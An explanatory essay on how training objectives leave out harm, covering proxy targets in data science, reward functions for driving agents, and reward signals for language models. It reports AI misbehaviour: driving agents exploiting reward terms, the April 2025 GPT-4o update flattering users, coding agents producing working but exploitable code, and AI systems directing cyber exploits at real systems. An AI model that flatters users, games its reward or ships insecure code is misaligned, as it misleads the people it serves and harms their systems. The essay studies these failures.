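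None of the targets measured whether the loan was good for the borrower. A dealer's approval partly reflects the chance of repayment, but it doesn't measure the harm to a borrower who falls behind, who can lose the car. CarCorp's customers were the dealers. The paper gives no sign that anyone proposed measuring this harm and was overruled. The researchers chose this project because its restatements were unusually easy to see, though they observed similar ones in other projects at the company.

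### Five criteria for a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. They asked each one about a past project and then set a hypothetical problem. The data scientists judged a possible target by five criteria:

- **Validity:** does it measure what the team cares about?
- **Simplicity:** can the team explain and maintain it?
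- **Predictability:** can a model predict it accurately?
- **Portability:** can the team use the same definition at other sites?
- **Resource requirements:** how much money, time and staff does it take?

These criteria often conflict. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool rejected a model with several outcomes because it made the code less reliable, although the model might have been more valid. Another data scientist stopped using a combined measure of student engagement because engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features.

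Participants were often flexible about validity but stricter about predictability. One required an AU-ROC of at least 0.7 to go ahead with a project. AU-ROC is the chance that a model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams are stricter about predictability because they can measure it with one number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

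If a target fails one of the criteria, a team can swap it for another. One researcher who wanted to predict complications from diabetes started with a heart condition. It proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood markers already in the data. The new target was controversial because those markers were so close to the definition of the outcome that an accurate prediction might reveal little. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a clinical model.

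Teams sometimes put validity ahead of other goals. Another data scientist had a model that accurately predicted test results for coeliac disease, then realized that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The clinic wanted to screen everyone, and the team found no way to correct for the difference, so the data scientist ended the project.

### How a crash term would score

Guerdan and colleagues did not study rare harms, so applying their criteria to crashes is an inference. The table compares crash harm with travel time for the van company that makes 10,000 trips a day.

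| Criterion | Travel time | Crash harm |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Good for cost and punctuality, poor for safety | Good for safety, but weakened by missing and misplaced reports |
| Simplicity | Minutes | A probability, a severity and a price |
| Predictability | Thousands of trips a day to check against | About 37 crashes a year to check against |
| Portability | Same meaning in every city | Reporting practices differ between places |
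| Resource requirements | The phone already records it | Outside crash records, traffic counts and a model |

Crash harm is the only valid measure of safety, but travel time does better on every other criterion. A team that relaxes the validity criterion first would therefore tend to choose travel time, even if everyone on it thinks crashes matter.

An outcome's rarity doesn't by itself lower AU-ROC, which compares trips that ended in a crash with trips that didn't, however many there are of each. But having few crashes makes the estimate less precise. With only 37, a standard approximation puts the margin of error at about 0.1 either way for a model whose true value is 0.7, so the company couldn't tell whether its model passed. Krumm and Horvitz had 15,401 crashes from city records, which would have been enough to tell, and their classifier would probably have passed.

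The team might instead predict hard braking in place of crashes. To judge whether hard braking is a good substitute, the team needs to compare the two measures wherever it has data on both, a step Guerdan and colleagues call bridging. One participant in their study needed to know how well students could read but had test scores from only a few schools. A model estimated reading ability from how students worked through an early online lesson, and the participant checked the estimates against the available scores. The Google study of hard braking similarly compared braking with crash records from California and Virginia. Without such a check, the team could keep changing its target until it had one that was easy to predict but had little to do with safety.

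### Cost in place of need

A well-documented case of a convenient measure replacing the one people wanted comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to decide which patients with complex needs get a place in programs that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. The developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

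Sicker patients cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poorer access to care, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

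Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness instead, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the qualifying group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase measures the gap, but a new target would not necessarily close all of it.

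To see how a new target would change the results, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients with the highest scores, about 3% of the total, under each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
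| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for 41% more of the chronic conditions and 27% less of the cost. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the program is for. If the only aim is to find expensive patients, total cost is the right target.

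The developer had reasons to choose cost. Insurers already record it, and the program was partly meant to save money. An actuaries' society had also compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programs mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall, so avoidable cost or illness would be a better target.

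The algorithm already used diagnosis codes as inputs, and the average patient had more than one chronic condition, so neither missing data nor rarity can explain the choice. When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, and worked with the existing data and training process. The developer could have made this change earlier, but apparently nobody had compared the scores with illness by race.

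Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so the new target may still understate their needs.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure. That is probably true of a check on whether cost reliably measures how much care people use. But comparing scores with blood tests separately for each group is also a fairly ordinary check, and it exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for finding the least biased of several targets and tests it on the cost example with only 1,024 patient records. A sample that small would not work for crashes, because they are too rare.

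### Metrics in product teams

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants tended to choose measures they could act on and explain. One team reported a single accuracy score, F1, because colleagues could follow "one number" even if they didn't know what it meant. *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026) reports that the requirements given to model builders rarely go beyond accuracy and data security. A team given only those requirements has no instruction to measure harm to anyone outside the company.

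These studies are more about how teams judge a finished product than what they train a model to do. Their samples are small. None of them followed a team that builds routers or a laboratory that trains leading AI models, and neither did the studies of CarCorp, health care and education. Interviews can show how people reason about a measure, but not how often they leave out a risk. The survey of Microsoft staff that van der Maden and colleagues cite found that 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc, but it didn't count what those metrics omitted.

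Teams can also move from a convenient measure to the one they want. Online shops often train product recommendations on clicks, which are plentiful. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) compared this with training on purchases in a twelve-day live test at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer. Training on purchases slightly reduced clicks but raised the value of sales more than five times as much as training on clicks did. The change took a few lines of code, but the shop had hundreds of thousands of purchases to learn from, could see the result within two weeks, and kept the extra revenue. A delivery company that switched from minimizing delivery time to minimizing crashes would have none of these advantages.

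One data scientist interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues starts instead by listing the outcomes that must not happen, then works out which hazards could lead to them and turns each hazard into a requirement with its own test. This approach treats harm as a set of design constraints, which don't require a crash count or a price on harm but also don't rank the options that pass.

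## Reward functions for driving agents

Many researchers train self-driving software by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program, or agent, drives in a simulator and learns to increase its score from a reward function. The simulator records every crash, so researchers don't depend on police reports. Even so, most of the reward functions in one audit gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash than to not driving at all.

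### What happens to an attribute the objective omits

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot changes the world to raise a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, such as time or money, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

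Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. So the robot would not yet have found the state that maximizes the proxy.

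For example, suppose a car's value to its owner is progress plus safety, in invented units. Neither can be less than 0, and progress² + safety² can be at most 100. The proxy includes only progress.

| Progress | Highest possible safety | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Optimizing progress at first raises the car's overall value, then lowers it to below where it started. The last tenth of a unit of progress, from 9.9 to 10, reduces safety by 1.41 units. An engineer who tested the system only up to a progress of 6 would conclude that the proxy worked well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in an example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The pattern occurred whichever two attributes the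 proxy included.

The harm depends on how low safety can fall. If some other control keeps safety at 7 or more, progress settles at 7.14 and the total is again 14.14, almost exactly the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving an attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If each unit of progress took away one unit of safety but was worth twice as much, zero safety would be the right choice.

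The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss of value. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This happens, for instance, when each extra unit of progress adds less value and requires giving up more of everything else. At least one attribute left out of the objective must also have a low enough minimum. In the car example, the minimum of 0 limits the loss to 4.14 units below the best total.

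Both theorems rest on assumptions that a real system may not meet:

- The proxy never changes, and more of a named attribute always raises it.
- Every attribute uses some of the shared resource.
- The robot optimizes completely and never stops at a result that is good enough.

The theorems therefore don't cover a proxy that stops rewarding progress above some level, or an agent whose training ends early. Driving also doesn't fit the second assumption, because safety can help progress as well as compete with it. A wrecked car can't make further progress, so even a proxy that rewards only progress gives the agent a reason to avoid crashes that end the trip, but not to avoid hitting a cyclist if the car can drive on.

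Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every unnamed attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the designer must protect things nobody has listed. The other is to update the proxy regularly, each time naming the attributes that yield the most value per unit of the resource. At the start of the car example, an extra unit of the resource yields about five times as much value from progress as from safety. The two yields are equal at 7.07, and the owner should stop the optimization there. Updating works only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

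An objective can also fail without omitting anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, because the designer cannot describe human preferences precisely enough. They prove a minimum for the information a safe objective must contain:

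information ≥ (1 / attainability) × information factor.

Attainability is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome if it tries. When attainability is low, the designer has to supply many alternatives. The information factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

The minimum can be small. In the paper's simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1% are safe, the agent has to reach a safe one at least half the time, and it can attain any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs take up. The minimum becomes prohibitive if safe outcomes are far rarer, and Marklund and colleagues think they are, at least for an AI agent that maintains a company's software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions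 or billions of alternatives.

The proof assumes that a designer who learns how good one outcome is learns nothing about any other. That is unrealistic for driving, since a designer who knows that hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h is terrible also knows that hitting one at 51 km/h is terrible. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum stays very large in a second version of the theorem, which groups similar outcomes, but they leave other forms of generalization to future work. Their results don't cover objectives that people keep updating, or systems whose training has finished. They also prove that an agent with limited abilities can use an imperfect objective to do better than one acting without any information, much as the car in the table gained value until progress reached 7.07.

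### Crashing or staying parked

Driving researchers usually include collisions in the reward, but often give them a tiny weight. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and training conditions, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

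Knox and colleagues compared a drive in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car. They could score both drives for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. They excluded the tenth because a collision appeared to be impossible in it.

The table gives their estimates for four of the nine. Only the last two scored the parked car higher.

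| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing intersections with a blocked view (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | About −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave the agent one point per metre of progress. The penalty for complete collision damage was 0.00002 points, equal to the reward for moving 0.02 millimetres. CIRL used a larger penalty of 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but it also gave the agent its speed in km/h as a reward ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the agent regained the 100 points in a sixth of a second. Both are cases of the units problem from the van example.

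Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but reasonable changes to those assumptions would not close a gap as large as the one between 16,900 and 0. One of the seven failures should be excused because its researchers were training an agent for a racing video game.

### The indifference point

Passing this test only means a crash that is certain to happen scores worse than staying parked. Knox and colleagues also calculated the reward function's indifference point, the crash rate above which staying parked scores better than driving.

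Suppose the car completes *n* trips for every trip that ends in a crash. Driving and staying parked score the same when

*n* × arrival + crash = (*n* + 1) × parked.

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (parked − crash) / (arrival − parked).

The car covers *n* full routes and half of another for each crash, so

distance per crash = (*n* + ½) × route length.

If a reward function gives +100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing halfway along a 1 km route, then *n* is 1 and driving is acceptable at one crash per 1.5 km.

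A safer standard would be one crash per 800,000 km, about the average on the safest type of road in the Google study of California and Virginia. This requires *n* to be 799,999.5, so the crash has to score about −80 million. On a 10 km route, −8 million would be enough. The same penalty can therefore imply different risk tolerances in different simulators, and a researcher who copies a reward function without checking the route length may change its risk tolerance by accident.

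The two reward functions that passed the first test had indifference points of one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km. The second belongs to LeTS-Drive, whose penalty grows with the square of the car's speed and exceeds 2,300 points at its average speed. But its routes were only about 40 metres long, and a parked car lost 120 points for wasted time. (The published calculation gives the crash drive a score of −515.71, which is correct only for a collision at zero speed. The stated result follows from about −2,342.)

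For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate.

The indifference point is the worst driving that a reward function still scores above not driving. It doesn't predict how a trained agent will drive, because an agent always scores more by crashing less. If the agent can avoid crashes without giving up anything else, any penalty above zero is enough incentive to do so.

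Recent results from self-play, in which many copies of an agent drive among each other, illustrate the difference. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, from Apple, reports an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents after 1.6 billion km of training. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, adopted its reward design, with a collision penalty of

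*C* × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second),

where *C* is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each agent. At 36 km/h, the penalty is at most 2 points. So an agent can become very safe in simulation with a small penalty, given enough practice.

The variety of that practice also matters. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained without human examples caused a crash in 42.8% of tests with simulated traffic when they had trained on 10 maps, and in 5.8% when they had trained on 1,000. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that agents trained by self-play rarely caused crashes when driving with agents of the same kind, but did much worse among cars controlled by a standard traffic model, whether their reward was simple or complex.

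The weight of the crash penalty matters when driving more safely means giving up other reward. In the example with +100 for arriving and −100 for crashing, the difference is 200 points, so a risky overtaking manoeuvre that gains one point is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a crash by less than 0.5 percentage points. With a penalty of 80 million, the limit would be about one in 80 million. An agent trained with the smaller penalty may learn to avoid every obvious crash and still take small risks to save a few seconds.

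### Why the penalties stayed small

A large penalty can teach the agent not to move. At the start of training it drives badly, and if each crash subtracts 80 million points, it scores best by staying parked. It then gets no practice and never improves.

With +100 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, the penalty at which driving and parking score the same depends on how well the agent already drives:

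| Drives that end in a crash | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 999,900 |
| 1 in 800,000 | About 80 million |

A penalty of 100 would make parking the better choice for a beginner that crashes on 90% of its drives, but would be far too lenient for an agent that crashes on 1%. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it, as the agent improves, to the value the designer would want on a real road. Another option is to start with an agent that already drives reasonably well, so that a strict penalty doesn't keep it parked. Either way, the final reward function describes what counts as good driving and should not depend on how well a particular agent can drive. Knox and colleagues left it to future work to show that agents can learn to drive from a reward function that passes their tests.

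A strict penalty also brings back the problem of rare events. Earlier teams typically trained on 1 to 10 million simulator steps. At a tenth of a second per step and 16 km/h, 10 million steps cover about 4,500 km. An agent that crashed once per 800,000 km would most likely finish such a run without a crash, so the 80 million points would never enter its score. Small penalties were therefore easier to defend when runs were this short. At the same crash rate, a run of 1.6 billion km would include about 2,000 crashes, which is enough to learn from.

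The way teams chose their weights probably favoured small penalties too. Eight teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. If a penalty is too large, the car stands still and anyone can see the problem after one run, but a penalty that is too small may go unnoticed because the agent drives well most of the time and takes only slightly too many risks. The teams did not give this explanation; it is an inference from how such tuning works.

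Knox and colleagues also object that weights tuned by trial and error may suit only the learning algorithm, roads and length of training used during tuning. If the team then compares several algorithms, the one it tuned with has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues accept adjusting the reward when the designer learns from an agent's behaviour that the original description of good driving was wrong. They also accept tuning temporary rewards meant to help the agent learn, if the designer keeps these separate from the real objective.

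In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function included terms for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. These terms are proxies, and some can make driving more dangerous. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the agent from moving away from a swerving driver.

Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every term in money, using official values for preventing deaths. They knew of no driving research that had done this. If a 1 km trip is worth $1 more to the passenger than staying at home, the $141,000 crash cost used for the Minneapolis detours would put the indifference point at one crash per 141,000 km, which is far stricter than any of the nine. People could also dispute each price separately.

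### Collision terms in 2025 and 2026

The audit covered research systems, most of which drove only in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Several newer research systems have similar weights.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give the agent up to 100 points for completing the route. After a collision, they end the drive and subtract 1 point. They kept that penalty small so that the agent "is not penalized for starting to drive". A crash halfway scores about 49 and staying parked scores 0, so the reward fails the first test. It also gives half the points for half a trip, although a passenger left halfway may have gained nothing.

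Jaeger and colleagues' agent nevertheless crashed less often than other agents trained by reinforcement learning. On a CARLA benchmark, its collision rate was 0.01 with pedestrians and 0.36 with vehicles, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach, an older agent with a more complicated reward. When they trained with Roach's reward on larger batches of data, the agent stood still on many routes, because a stationary car still collected points for its position and direction. Some agents also learned to wait at green lights, since they earned points for standing still once the light turned red. The fear that an agent won't move is therefore justified, but a large collision penalty is only one possible cause.

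*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. The agent may continue after a collision, so a drive with one crash that still reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than staying parked. If a crash instead ended the drive halfway, driving and staying parked would score the same on average at one crash per 1.25 routes' worth of driving.

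Some designers set different penalties for different victims. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) is +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road also gets −15. Counting only these terms, one pedestrian collision per 1.1 routes would be acceptable, but safe reinforcement learning methods often add a separate limit on harm.

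Other designers cancel the progress reward after a crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) replaces the score for a whole 3.2-second stretch with −5 if the agent collides at any point in it, so a crash always scores lower than standing still. But if each of the 32 steps can earn up to one point, a perfect stretch scores about 27, and five stretches with crashes plus one perfect stretch would still add up to roughly zero. The agent also loses its future rewards after a crash, which makes the real penalty larger.

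Few of these papers explain why a weight has the value it does. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives two thirds of the weight on its continuous terms to keeping a safe distance because the task is safety-critical, which justifies a high weight but not that specific value. *CORAL* (2026) changes its weights during training, as Knox and colleagues recommended for collisions. At each stage, it also raises the bonus for arriving, so the crash penalty would have to grow faster than the bonus to make the agent more cautious.

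A growing number of teams first train the agent to imitate recorded driving and then add rewards. *Apollo World* (2026) explains that its imitation objectives "do not directly penalize" collisions, so a later stage of training does. The later stage in *WorldRFT* (2025) gives a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. On its own, this reward would never score driving higher than staying parked. The agent keeps driving because it has already learned to, and because another term penalizes it for straying far from that learned behavior. This is close to the second option Knox and colleagues proposed, which is to start with a good agent.

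Training can also cancel out a carefully chosen weight. *FocusDrive* (2026) generates several plans for each scene, scores them on collisions, progress, comfort and other factors, and reinforces the better ones. It divides the differences in score by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose half the plans in one scene crash and score 0, half the plans in another are slightly uncomfortable and score 0.99, and the rest in both scenes score 1. After the division, the differences are equally large in both scenes, so training pushes as hard against slight discomfort as against a crash. *AR-WAM* (2026) avoids this by dividing by the same number in every scene, which leaves the difference in the first scene 100 times as large.

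Companies with driverless vehicles combine rewards with constraints. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a separate program that checks each path on the road before the car takes it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this check a "hard backstop" against paths that risk a collision. PlusAI's software for driverless trucks proposes several paths and screens them for collisions before the truck takes one (PlusAI, 2026).

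Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That result reflects the whole system, including the sensors and the final check, so it doesn't show how heavily the reward penalizes collisions. Neither company's account gives that weight or the collision probability at which the check rejects a path. Among the paths that pass, the car's choice still depends on how its objective weighs the remaining risk against progress.

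## Training objectives for language models

Developers also train large language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for writing good replies or completing tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that can already continue text and train it on examples of ideal replies. The model then writes replies to many prompts, the engineers rate them with several reward signals, and training makes higher-rated replies more likely. The signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI considers whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

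This training objective includes a term for harm, unlike the objective of most routers. It can still miss a particular harm if none of its signals detect it.

### What the two main kinds of reward count

One kind of reward comes from a reward model. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and engineers train a second model to predict their choices. The usual formula is

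chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Language models are often trained with a reward score fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if reply A scores one point higher than reply B, there is a 73% chance that people prefer A. The score therefore measures approval, and a harm lowers it only if the people who compared the replies noticed the harm and minded it.

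The other kind of reward comes from a result that a program can check. For a coding task, the program runs a set of tests, and the reward is the share the code passes, or 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to compute, and a model can't raise it by sounding confident. But *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but also lets a specially crafted archive write files outside the intended folder. If every test uses an ordinary archive, the flawed importer gets the same reward as a secure one.

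| Harm | Score from a reward model | Score from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting or openly dangerous reply | Falls if raters object | Unchanged |
| Security flaw in code | Falls only if a rater spots it | Unchanged unless a test attacks the code |
| Deleted files or damage to someone else's system | Falls only if a rater sees what the agent did | Unchanged unless a test checks for it |
| Harm that builds up over months, such as dependence on a chatbot | Unchanged, or higher if users enjoy the replies | Unchanged |

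The table describes the basic version of each reward. A developer can show raters a full record of an agent's actions, or write a test that fails if any unrelated file has changed, but someone has to think of the harm first. Otherwise, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the reward does not discourage it.

AI systems have already damaged other people's systems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. A gap in the reward is only one possible cause of such incidents.

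### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy and acknowledges that it raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

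A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job tomorrow to sell homemade candles.

| Reply | Primary signal | User ratings | Total if ratings have a weight of 0.25 | Total if ratings have a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 1.5 |

The candid reply always scores 0.2 points higher on the primary signal. The flattering reply scores 0.4 points higher on the ratings, which are multiplied by a weight, so its total score is higher once that weight exceeds 0.5. OpenAI's account does not include the real weights.

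In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a commentary on the episode, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. Lambert's claim that reinforcement learning always pursues the simplest of several rewards is too strong, because the outcome in the example depends on the weight.

Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company's safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals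 from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the new reward had just trained the model to earn good ratings. Similarly, a router that minimizes travel time would do well in a test of travel time. The van company's five-day test had too few trips to detect extra crashes, but more users would not have fixed OpenAI's test, because people who enjoy flattery would still have rated it well.

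OpenAI watched the model's behaviour over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It said it might block a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the process and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. These measures constrain what OpenAI may release. It is unclear from the account whether OpenAI dropped the ratings signal or reduced its weight, so the training objective may have stayed the same while the check before release became stricter.

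### Code that works but isn't secure

Users noticed the flattery within days. They are much less likely to notice a security flaw in code, because the program appears to work until someone attacks it. Researchers can measure such flaws by attacking the code themselves.

Wu, Ge and colleagues built 450 coding tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the code that had contained the flaw, sometimes with the whole file or much of the surrounding program, and had an AI agent rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the new code worked, and another attacked it. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code for only 25.1%.

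In one task, an agent running Kimi-K3 had to rewrite part of a Java program that imports archives. It wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could control which program components were loaded. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same file reader and passed all the tests.

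The researchers then ran four of the agents again with one extra sentence, which asked for code that was secure as well as functional.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

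For GPT-5.6-Sol, the reminder raised the secure share by 21.5 percentage points and lowered the working share by 1.5 points. A reward that counts only working code would therefore score the less secure set slightly higher. Suppose the reward were

share that works + *w* × share that works and is secure.

Any weight above about 0.07 (1.5 / 21.5) would then favour the more secure set. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gained little from the reminder, the weight would have to exceed 2.9.

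The reminder doesn't explain how to write secure code, so three of the four models could already avoid many of the flaws but did so only when asked. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, likewise finds that current models broadly understand secure coding but may still write working code that is open to attack. Lack of knowledge is also part of the problem, since even with the reminder, more than half of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions failed one of the two sets of tests.

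Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests could be a cause. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they compared finished models without varying their training. Their review of failed attempts also suggests another cause, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw. In those cases the flaw came from the people who wrote the original, although a reward that included security might have trained the model not to repeat it.

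The researchers chose tasks in which human programmers had already made a serious mistake, and favoured the harder ones, so the 25.1% is not an estimate for everyday code either. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly deployed applications that people had built by describing what they wanted to an AI agent, and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. It rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity, and attributed them to agents that forgot security requirements, put immediate functionality first or never recognized the requirements. Comparing agents with people would require the same count for applications that people wrote.

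### Is the gap closing?

In an earlier test, reported in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best of 12 combinations of model and agent software solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% securely. The 11.8% can't be compared directly with the 25.1% because the tasks were different.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, avoided this problem by giving the same 119 small tasks to 32 models from seven developers, 100 times each. They defined the gap as the share of programs that work minus the share that work and are secure. Among the developers' newest leading models, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

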